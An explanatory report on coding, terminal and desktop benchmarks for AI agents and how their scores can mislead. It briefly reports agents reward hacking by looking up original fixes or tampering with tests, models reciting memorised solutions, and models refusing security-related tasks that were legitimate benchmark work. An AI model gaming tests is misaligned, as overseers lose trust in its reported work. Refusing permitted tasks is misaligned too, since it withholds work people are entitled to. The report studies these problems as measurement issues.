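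People make errors of judgment on live systems too. Traugott and Brown describe a colleague who wanted to empty a folder that normally gave access to a development team's shared source code. He first tried to disconnect the code, but the command failed. His pager went off while he was dealing with the failure, and when he came back he ran the delete command with the code still connected. Nobody had backed up the code for quite some time. A script that stopped at the first error would have saved it, and stopping at the first error would also help an agent that sends several commands at once.

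## Results on coding benchmarks

Programming is the easiest part of an agent's work to measure. Researchers can copy a program, let an agent change the copy and run tests on the result, which is much harder to do with a company's live database. In November 2026, the best agents scored just under 60 out of 100 on a leading index of coding benchmarks. How much that score reflects their usefulness depends on where the tasks come from and what counts as a solution.

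### From a bug report to a score

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, set the pattern for many later benchmarks. Its tasks come from the history of 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. In each case, someone reported a problem, called an issue, and a developer later fixed it with a pull request. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark uses that history:

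1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix.
2. The agent edits the code. Its changes make up a patch.
3. The benchmark software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should now pass, which checks that the problem is gone. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the patch broke nothing else.
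4. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

The tests usually come from the developer's own pull request. They check one particular solution, so they may reject another that works equally well.

OpenAI found many unfair tasks in the original SWE-bench. It had engineers review 1,699 tasks from the benchmark, with three people judging each one, and in August 2024 it published 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon routinely reported their scores on it when they released new models.

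### Why SWE-bench Verified stopped separating the best models

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It chose 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

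Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required something the issue never mentioned. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so an agent that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails. In another, the developer had fixed three problems in a mathematical function at once, and the tests check all three although the task describes only one.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the others are sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty, compared with the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated earlier. An agent that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%, so the leading models had little left to gain by writing better code.

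Some models passed faulty tasks anyway, apparently because they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these, a Django task, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. The model's chain of thought mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

OpenAI looked for more leaks by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the issue and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI published examples but didn't report the share of tasks for which each model reproduced such details, so the effect on the models' scores is unclear.

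### Harder tests with some of the same faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, as a replacement. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

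Some of the broken tasks were too easy because their tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch could pass. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers identified 249. That leaves 531 or 482 sound tasks, but the leading model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second.

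Another successor, DeepSWE (unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview), has 113 problems in five languages. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, it draws its problems from private code to reduce the risk that models have already seen them. Like its predecessors, it mainly tests whether the code works, though a project may reject a working patch for other reasons.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

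METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 patches written by five models. The patches solved issues from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written them. All the patches in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's tests.

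METR also had the maintainers review 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' review than on the tests. Some rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

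METR's study covered 95 tasks, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The models had only one try, while a human contributor normally gets comments and can revise the patch. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and better instructions or a round of feedback might have made many of the patches acceptable.

### FrontierCode

FrontierCode is designed to include the maintainers' judgment in the score. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released the first version in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so the agent has to work out more from the surrounding code.

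The maintainers also defined what an acceptable patch looks like, and the benchmark checks each part of that definition in a different way:

| What the maintainers want to know | How the benchmark checks |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to the names the agent chose |
| Does the project still build and follow its formatting rules? | The project's own commands |
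| Would the agent's tests have caught the problem? | Running them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does the patch change only what it has to? | Limits on the files and number of lines it changes |
| Is the code readable and in keeping with the project? | A language model that compares the patch with written criteria |

Some of these checks are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. If it passes them all, its score depends on how well it does on the other checks.

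One task asks for a single function that prints every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changes the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of these warnings will be saved. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. The objection is reasonable, but in practice a maintainer would probably ask for a correction, which the agent could make in a minute.

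The writers of each task looked for weaknesses in its grading by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution and to fail with a good one. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but describe it in one place as fewer wrong solutions accepted and in another as fewer grading errors of any kind. The figure comes from Cognition's own analysis.

Claude Opus 4.8 led at launch, with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Scores rose quickly, and by late October Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 56% on version 1.1, which also has 100 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

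Cognition released version 2.0, with 132 tasks, that same week. Tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, put Opus 5.5 first with 46%, followed by three models with 42%. A patch that clears every blocker scores between 70% and 100%, so an average of 46% means that between 46% and 66% of Opus 5.5's patches did so. At least a third of its patches would therefore not have been acceptable as submitted.

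Cognition keeps the tasks secret so that they can't leak into training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to audit them the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench. An agent may still be able to find the original fix online, because the projects are public and the agents have internet access.

### The Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis combines FrontierCode with two other benchmarks in its Coding Agent Index. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives the three parts equal weight:

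- FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 tasks.
- Terminal-Bench 4.1, with 66 tasks that agents carry out through typed commands.
- SWE-Atlas-QnA, with 124 questions about how a program works. An answer counts only if it meets every criterion on a list.

Only the first part measures whether an agent can write a patch that a maintainer would accept. The index averages each agent's results over three attempts at every task, so it doesn't show how consistent an agent is.

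The leading scores on November 18, from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), were nearly equal, but the costs were not:

| Model and harness | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, Antigravity CLI | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Code | 58 | $15.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 58 | $12.61 |

The one-point lead means little, since solving two more of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks would close it. All three models ran at high effort settings, which make them reason longer and cost more. The costs cover model use at standard prices but not the time a person spends reading the patches to find the bad ones.

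A model's overall ranking is also a poor guide to how well it programs. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) calls it "bad at software engineering".

The index can't be used to track progress over more than a few weeks, because its tests keep changing. Since May 2026, Artificial Analysis has replaced a selection of SWE-bench Pro tasks with DeepSWE, then FrontierCode 1.1, then FrontierCode 2.0. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a top score of 70 in early September. The top score in late October was 62. Opus 5.5's score fell from 62 to 58 between October and November. The scores most likely fell because the tests became harder.

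Artificial Analysis gives a zero to any attempt that passes by reward hacking, and publishes the share of such attempts separately. In FrontierCode, a program searches the record of each attempt for signs that the agent looked up the original fix. Clear cases get a zero at once, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviews the doubtful ones. In Terminal-Bench, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 checks the full record of every passing attempt for copied answers or changes to the tests.

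These rates are not comparable across benchmarks, because the rules differ. They also understate how often agents try to cheat, because they exclude agents that tamper with the tests and still fail, and agents that search online for the solution, find nothing and then solve the task themselves.

A score may also include another model's work. A model may refuse tasks that involve finding security flaws. If the harness then switches to a different model that finishes the task, the result still counts toward the first model's score.

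### Private company code

Most programmers work on private code that follows their company's own rules. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built from such code, which the company licensed from other businesses. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted ten tasks, eight times each. The best combination, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 31 of its 80 runs (38.8%). GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex succeeded in 33.8%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.2%.

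One task asks the agent to repair a billing service that has stopped charging tax, and a repair that meets most of the requirements can still produce wrong invoices. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some charge none. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code must report this but still issue the invoice. After payment, the code must send a record of the sale back to the tax service.

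Fable 5.1 had led the Coding Agent Index that same month with a score of 70, but the gap doesn't show that private code alone makes agents fail. The index also included questions about how programs work, while the Real-SWE tasks require changes that can span several parts of an application. Ten tasks are too few to represent company software in general, since a single task that an agent always solves adds ten points to its score. Specific Labs chose the tasks, and because it builds benchmarks from private code, it benefits if that code turns out to be a harder test.

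Larger collections of real work exist, but they measure different things. Tang and colleagues' study of real coding sessions counted developers' objections instead of measuring a pass rate on a fixed set of tasks. METR's study has a clear standard of acceptance and more tasks than Real-SWE, but its tasks all come from public projects.

### From a benchmark task to an unattended job

Before an agent starts a benchmark task, people have already done much of the work of managing it. They have chosen a problem with a known solution, described it, supplied the right code, set a time limit and written the checks on the result. The owner of the broken web server did none of this, so the agent had to find the problem, decide how much to fix and judge when the site was working properly.

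Mistakes in a benchmark also have no lasting effects, because every attempt starts with a fresh copy of the code. A failed patch scores zero regardless of how much harm it would have done or whether the agent admits the failure, so the score alone can't show whether an agent is safe to leave unsupervised.

In other respects, benchmarks are stricter than ordinary work. The agent usually can't ask what an unclear instruction means or improve its patch after a review, and a faulty test may reject a correct solution. Developers who give an agent well-described changes and read every patch may therefore get more useful work from it than they would expect from its score, but this advantage disappears when nobody reviews the work.

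Epoch AI has tested models on programming and other work that it needed done anyway. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two were at the top of its own index of AI capabilities.

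## Results on terminal, administration and desktop benchmarks

An agent that administers a computer changes the machine directly, instead of producing a patch that someone can read first, as a coding agent does. A benchmark for this work therefore has to provide a machine and inspect it afterwards. By late 2026, the best agents completed about two thirds of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks. But a model that leads on one benchmark can do much worse on another, so no single score measures how well agents operate computers.

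### The parts of a Terminal-Bench task

One Terminal-Bench task, which Vals AI uses as its example, asks the agent to train a fastText model, a simple text classifier, on Yelp reviews. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, list the four parts that make up every task:

- The instruction describes the goal in plain language.
- The container is an isolated environment with its own files and installed software, including any data the task needs.
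- The tests check the result after the agent has finished. For a text classifier, they can load the saved model and measure its accuracy on new reviews.
- The reference solution is a script that completes the task, which proves that the task is possible.

Epoch AI points out that the agent must work out for itself which steps to take. It has to keep track of the machine's files and running programs while doing so.

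Since version 3.0, the benchmark has copied the agent's output to a second container and run the tests there. The output may be a program, a database snapshot or a virtual machine's disk image. Using a separate container makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests, but it also usually prevents the tests from detecting damage outside the output. An agent that deleted unrelated files while training the classifier could still pass.

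Terminal-Bench lets agents use the internet during the test and simply tells them not to look for solutions to the task, an instruction it calls "surprisingly effective".

### From 89 tasks to 66

Terminal-Bench began in May 2025 with 80 tasks, and its developers have replaced it several times since. The table combines the version history in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* with high scores from several testers. The 2.0 score is the highest among the eight models that *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared. The 2.1 score is OpenAI's own figure for a system that uses several agents at once, listed in R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). The 4.0 score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*.

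| Version | Released | Tasks | High score | Reason for the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | 82.7%, GPT-5.5 | Harder and better-checked tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 91.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Faults in 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 42.7%, Claude Opus 5 | Scores on 2.1 too high and too close together |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 67.2%, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Time limits too short, some tasks faulty or too easy |

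The new tasks in version 3.0 separated the models better. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on version 3.0. The tasks also went beyond programming, and their outputs included music scores, engineering drawings and formal proofs. Before accepting a task, the team runs a leading agent on it, checks that the reference solution works, and has another agent try to cheat.

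Version 4.0 added no tasks. Its developers set a flat limit of eight hours per task, because some agents had been failing only for lack of time or computing power. They fixed 19 tasks and removed eight others. Two were too easy, two had public solutions, two were refused by models, and two had unresolved faults.

These changes affected some models more than others. Fable 5's score rose from 33.8% on version 3.0 to 44.5% on version 4.0, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 14.6% to 12.4%. Neither model had been retrained, so the differences come from the benchmark, the settings or chance.

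Version 4.1, which the Coding Agent Index uses, has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 but updated tests. The Terminal-Bench team changes the first number when agents must attempt the tasks again, and the second when testers only need to regrade saved outputs.

The leading scores on 4.0 are too close to rank the models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1%, and a single task is worth 1.5 points. Costs differ far more than scores. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2%, but a full run cost about $3,300 with Astra and $600 with Sol.

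### Tasks from recorded terminal sessions

Chu and colleagues argue that experts who write benchmark tasks tend to produce puzzles, because they are trying to make the tasks hard. TerminalWorld instead uses 80,870 recordings that people had shared on asciinema, a website for recordings of terminal sessions. Software based on language models turned the recordings into tasks in four steps:

1. It discarded recordings that were trivial, unsafe or impossible to reproduce, which left 9,492.
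2. From each of these, it worked out what the person had been trying to achieve. It wrote an instruction that described only the result, and a cleaned-up script of the person's commands as the reference solution.
3. It built a container in which that script would run, repairing the container after each error. This worked for 5,035 recordings.
4. It wrote tests and tried them out three ways. The full script had to pass every test, doing nothing had to fail every test, and an incomplete script had to fail at least one. That left 1,530 tasks.

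The main results are for 200 of these tasks, which four of the researchers also checked by hand. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 62.5%, and the eight models averaged 54.8%. GPT-5.5, which ranked first on Terminal-Bench 2.0, scored only 53.5%. Across the eight models, scores on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Chu and colleagues take this as evidence that Terminal-Bench fails to capture some skills that real terminal work requires. They may be right, but the correlation is based on only eight models. Its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship. Each TerminalWorld score also has a margin of error of about seven points either way, while only 13.5 points separate the best model from the worst. In addition, every model used the same harness on TerminalWorld,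 but the Terminal-Bench scores were officially reported figures, which can come from different harnesses.

Success rates varied widely by type of work. On average, the models completed 87.5% of the tasks that involved setting up an environment and 78.1% of those that involved building and testing software, but only 39.3% of the debugging and testing tasks and 28.1% of those that required making something run faster. Opus 4.7 completed 83.3% of the cloud and infrastructure tasks but 67.9% of those that involved containers. Agents seem to be better at installing a system than at finding out why one is failing, which is less predictable work.

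In 55.3% of the failed runs, the agent never used a specialized tool that the reference solution relied on. One agent spent 56 rounds trying to assemble a DjVu document (a format for scanned pages) byte by byte, although the container already had two programs for making such files. But missing the expected tool doesn't always cause a failure, because agents often succeeded by another route. In the successful runs, the agent's commands typically overlapped with the person's by only about a fifth.

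Failures made up 43% of attempts but 63% of the total cost, because agents kept exploring even when they were making no progress.

For safety and privacy reasons, TerminalWorld excludes recordings that contain destructive commands or expose passwords. This removes some of the situations in which an administrator's mistakes do the most harm.

### Everyday tasks in messy folders

Much of what people ask a personal assistant to do involves old emails, duplicate files and appointments that have changed. ShellBench tests agents on 100 tasks of this kind. The OpenClaw Foundation, which supports an open-source harness for personal assistants called OpenClaw, launched the benchmark in November 2026. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (*ShellBench*, 2026) grouped more than 10 million real requests by topic, and developers then built tasks around the common topics. Four people checked each task. The median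 starting folder for 90 of the tasks contains 188 files.

In one task, a user asks the agent to pick a dinner spot for Zainab and three others that evening. The agent has 180 files to consult:

- A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email from that afternoon says it is closed for a private event.
- Baan Thai has a table free, but at a different branch from the one in central London.
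- One guest can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame.
- Zainab has to be back online by 8:45.
- A relative's private message is among the files, and the recommendation must not reveal it.

The right answer is Kesar Kitchen, which has a confirmed booking and a voucher. The agent must write a short note that recommends it, rules out the alternatives, and names the files that settled the budget and timing questions.

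A language model grades the note against nine criteria, and an attempt passes only if the note meets all nine. Of 846 attempts by different models and harnesses, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because they didn't name all the required sources. The agent is asked for "the exact files" but isn't told that a pass requires five specific records, so some of these failures seem harsh. Still, naming the sources lets the user check the recommendation without opening 180 files.

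The study now covers 19 models and five harnesses, with 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed most often, at 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 61.4%. Sol cost about 19 cents per attempt, compared with $1.10 for Astra.

The harness made little difference on average. Pi, a small open-source harness, had the highest mean at 44.7%, and OpenAI's Codex had the lowest at 42.2%. OpenClaw, whose developers helped run the study, averaged 43.0%. But some models did much worse in particular harnesses. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in Pi but 55.4% in Claude Code, while Fable 5.2, made by the same company as Claude Code, did slightly better there than in Pi. Among the five best models, the choice of harness mattered about as much as the choice of model.

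Consistency was similar to that in earlier tests of software repair and desktop work. GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks, twice the rate expected if every attempt had the same independent 62.5% chance of passing. It passed at least once on 75.1%. So it reliably completed about half of the tasks, failed every attempt at a quarter, and completed the remaining quarter only some of the time. The 48.8% and 75.1% figures describe the same sets of three attempts, so *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) is wrong to describe the model's accuracy as falling from 75% to 49% when the test was repeated.

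The grading adds some uncertainty. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When people judged a sample of 278 criteria without seeing its verdicts, they agreed with it on 89.9%. They disagreed with a fifth of its "fail" verdicts but only 6% of its "pass" verdicts. Koc and colleagues didn't repeat this check for whole tasks, where one wrong verdict can change the result.

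### How often agents do something unsafe

Benchmarks for terminal agents mostly score the final outcome, and Bin and colleagues found that they cover recovery from errors and control of side effects unevenly. ShellBench is a partial exception because more than half of its grading criteria concern safety. Each safety criterion describes either something the agent must avoid, such as recommending a payment twice, or a precaution it must take.

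The agent failed at least one safety criterion in 17.1% of all attempts and in 11.2% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion. The second figure is more worrying because a user who checked only whether the work was correct would have accepted those unsafe attempts.

The table shows results for some of the models. The third column leaves out attempts that failed every criterion. In those attempts, the agent most likely delivered nothing.

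| Model | Pass rate | Failed a safety criterion | Failed one although the work was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 15.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 37.0% | 25.7% | 22.9% |

Better models generally had fewer safety failures, but pass rates did not reliably predict safety. Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra had almost the same pass rate, yet Gemini's otherwise correct work was unsafe more than three times as often. The harness mattered much less, with average failure rates ranging from 16.1% to 18.1% across harnesses.

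The safety criteria vary a great deal in seriousness and some penalize an omission, so these figures don't mean that agents caused harm in a sixth of their attempts. Koc and colleagues list the most frequently failed safety criteria for 17 tasks chosen for public release. The first on that list comes from a task in which a parent has a work call that may clash with collecting a child from school. In 76.4% of attempts, the agent's plan didn't properly cover the school run, and a parent who followed it without thinking might have been late.

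Other failures would worry a business more. In 40.2% of attempts at a task about freight invoices, agents recommended paying twice, gave a wrong total or made a similar mistake. In 15.4% of attempts at a task about preparing files to send outside a company, they left in material that should have stayed private. This included passwords and links that would give an outsider access, and less sensitive items such as invoice details.

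The judge's safety verdicts are also uncertain. Human reviewers confirmed only 10 of the 17 failures they checked, which suggests that the judge is too strict. They also overturned 3 of the 84 passes they checked. Because passes are far more common than failures, even a small error rate among them could mean that the judge missed many unsafe results. The true rate may therefore be higher or lower than 17.1%.

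### Repairing live services

None of these benchmarks requires the agent to repair a service while people are using it, but a few others simulate this by deliberately breaking a working system. AIOpsLab, which researchers at Microsoft and several universities published in 2025, starts an application made up of many small services, sends it simulated traffic, and then uses a script to inject a fault. For example, the script may change a port number in a settings file so that one service can no longer reach another, or revoke a service's access to its database.

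The script determines what went wrong, so the benchmark has a correct diagnosis to compare with the agent's. It sets separate tasks for noticing a fault, locating the faulty service, identifying the cause and repairing the system. For the repair, it checks whether the whole application is healthy again, because an agent can fix one service and break another.

Scoring diagnosis and repair separately makes sense because an agent can succeed at either without the other. Restarting every service may clear an error without revealing its cause, and the error will then probably return. A test that only fetched the home page would have passed the web-server repair, even though the disk was going to fill again.

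Artificial Analysis runs a version of IBM's ITBench that tests only diagnosis. The agent receives a saved record of an incident on Kubernetes, software that runs an application's components across many machines. The record includes alerts, events, the paths of individual requests and a map of how the components connect. The agent has to name the components or settings that caused the failure. Every agent gets the same evidence, but none of them repairs a live system, so the test doesn't measure the risk of a bad repair.

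Agents also still struggle to change business records correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the best score Snorkel AI lists on SnorkelRevOps, at 18.4%. That benchmark tests agents on the systems and controls companies use to manage sales and revenue. Artificial Analysis runs a similar test, EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, which covers eight areas of business and grades the final state of the databases instead of the agent's report.

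Agents seem to have less trouble finding their way around an unfamiliar network. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. However, safeguards were off, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

### Graphical desktops

Some programs have no text commands, so an agent can use them only by looking at the screen and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes. This makes it harder to tell what has happened. A failed shell command usually returns an error message, but Bin and colleagues note that on a desktop the agent has to infer the state of the system mostly from what is visible.

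OSWorld, the best-known desktop benchmark, has 369 tasks in real programs, and a separate script checks the result of each task. When it appeared in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%.

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 much longer workflows. Snorkel AI ranks Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting first, with 44.3% of workflows completed within 500 steps. The same model completed 36.9% at a lower setting. The human result of 72% is for the original tasks, and comparing it with the newer score would misstate the gap between agents and people because the new tasks may be harder for people too. Opus 5 dates from July 2026 and several stronger models have appeared since, so 44.3% probably understates what agents can do now.

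### Why the scores differ so much

Some of the models that did best on Terminal-Bench 4.0 did far worse on ShellBench. In the table, the first three Terminal-Bench scores come from Artificial Analysis and the other two from the benchmark's leaderboard. Each ShellBench score is the model's average across the harnesses at its highest tested effort setting.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ShellBench |
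|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 65.2% | 56.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 64.1% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 52.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 64.3% |

Two of these models did better on ShellBench than on Terminal-Bench, so neither benchmark is simply harder than the other. Terminal-Bench tasks mostly require technical skill and have a definite result that a program can check. ShellBench tasks are technically easy, but the agent has to notice which of several conflicting records is current and include everything the user asked for.

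How developers choose tasks largely determines a benchmark's first scores. In its call for contributions to version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team wanted the best models to solve at most 30% of the tasks, and the best score at launch was 34.4%. For Terminal-Bench-Science, a related benchmark of research work, developers accepted 70 tasks from 920 proposals and rejected any that leading systems already solved easily. Its best score at launch was 30.0%. A low first score on this kind of benchmark may therefore not last. Snorkel AI now lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% on the same benchmark.

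TerminalWorld's 200 checked tasks favor longer command sequences and specialized tools, though the benchmark didn't select tasks for being unsolved. ShellBench started from common requests, but its reviewers also considered difficulty, which they judged partly from attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Neither score is an estimate of how often an agent would succeed on an average day's requests.

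Strict grading can affect scores as much as the choice of tasks. On the dinner task, 26% of attempts passed, but 87% would have passed without the requirement to name sources. Across ShellBench, 48.3% of attempts met every correctness criterion, and 42.9% also met the safety criteria. Scores for the same work would be much higher with partial credit.

Agents seem to fail on ShellBench less because they can't find the right file among hundreds in messy folders than because they leave out information they have found, which may be the main cause of failure. Rubio-Licht reports that 51% of the failures in the first version of the study involved missing information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it.

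Testing conditions also change scores, by similar amounts in three unrelated comparisons. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI reported a score of 88% for GPT-5.5, which scored about 81% with a simpler harness. On TerminalWorld, Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 45.0% and 62.5% depending on the harness, but much of that gap came from containers that failed to start. Without those cases, the range was 57.3% to 64.8%. On ShellBench, switching harnesses typically changed a model's score by up to 8.3 points. A lead of less than about eight points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, unless both used the same harness.

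The effort setting can affect scores even more. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of its ShellBench attempts at the lowest setting and 66.4% at the highest, while Gemini 4 Carbon did slightly worse when it reasoned for longer. An owner who runs an agent at a lower effort setting than the one used for a published score may get noticeably worse results.

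## How reliability changes with task length and repetition

A benchmark score averages over tasks of many lengths, but someone who wants to leave an agent alone with a job needs to know how likely it is to finish a job of that length, and whether it would succeed again next time. Real agents violate the assumptions of the simplest calculation, which makes long jobs look hopeless, so they can be more or less reliable than it predicts.

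### How errors add up

Suppose a job has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all n right is pⁿ. At 99% per step, the agent completes 37% of 100-step jobs but only about one in 23,000 jobs of 1,000 steps.

Voting can reduce these errors. Suppose the harness asks the model for each step three times, independently, and accepts any answer given at least twice. If each try is right with probability p, all three are right with probability p³ and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the vote is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is 99%, the vote is right 99.97% of the time, and the agent completes 97% of 100-step jobs using three times as many model calls.

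| Right per try | 100 steps, one try each | 100 steps, best of three | 1,000 steps, one try each | 1,000 steps, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 48% | Almost 0% | 0.07% |
| 99% | 37% | 97% | 0.004% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99.97% | 37% | 99.7% |

Taking a majority vote over several tries helps only when each try is usually right. If each try is right 40% of the time, the majority of three tries is right only 35% of the time. An agent that fails most week-long jobs therefore gains nothing by voting over three attempts at the whole job, but it may gain a lot by voting on small steps that it usually gets right.

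### Repaired errors and repeated errors

The calculation treats every error as fatal, but agents repair many of their mistakes. When a command fails with an error message, the agent can correct the command and carry on. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors completes 90% of 100-step jobs instead of 37%.

For its original paper on task length, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR read failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and by a newer model. It concluded that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback, which makes errors hard to notice.

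Voting can also help less than the calculation suggests, because separate tries may share a mistake. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong on average, including one step in a thousand that it misreads the same way on every try, and its other errors are independent. A majority vote of three tries at each step then completes 88% of 100-step jobs, compared with 97% if all errors were independent. More votes cannot raise the 88% much above 90%.

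The chance of getting a step right can also depend on the length of the whole task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, the model had to multiply the previous result by a number from one list and add a number from the other. Each problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got all 24 shared steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long version.

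The accuracy of a second model, gpt-oss-20b, on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the problem continued to step 96. For Qwen3-8B, the main cause seems to have been the longer lists in the prompt, since accuracy also fell when it received the long lists but had to report only the first 24 results. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists explained about half of the drop. Both models are small and had to do the arithmetic in text, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier agents. Still, these results are a reason to design harnesses that give each sub-agent only the information it needs.

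### A million steps without an error

The most extreme use of small steps and voting so far is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). Its system of language models solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 required moves correctly. Apple's researchers had seen models break down on the same puzzle at about eight disks.

Each call to a model handled one move. The call received only the information needed to choose that move, rather than a long history of earlier moves, and returned the move along with the information needed for the next call.

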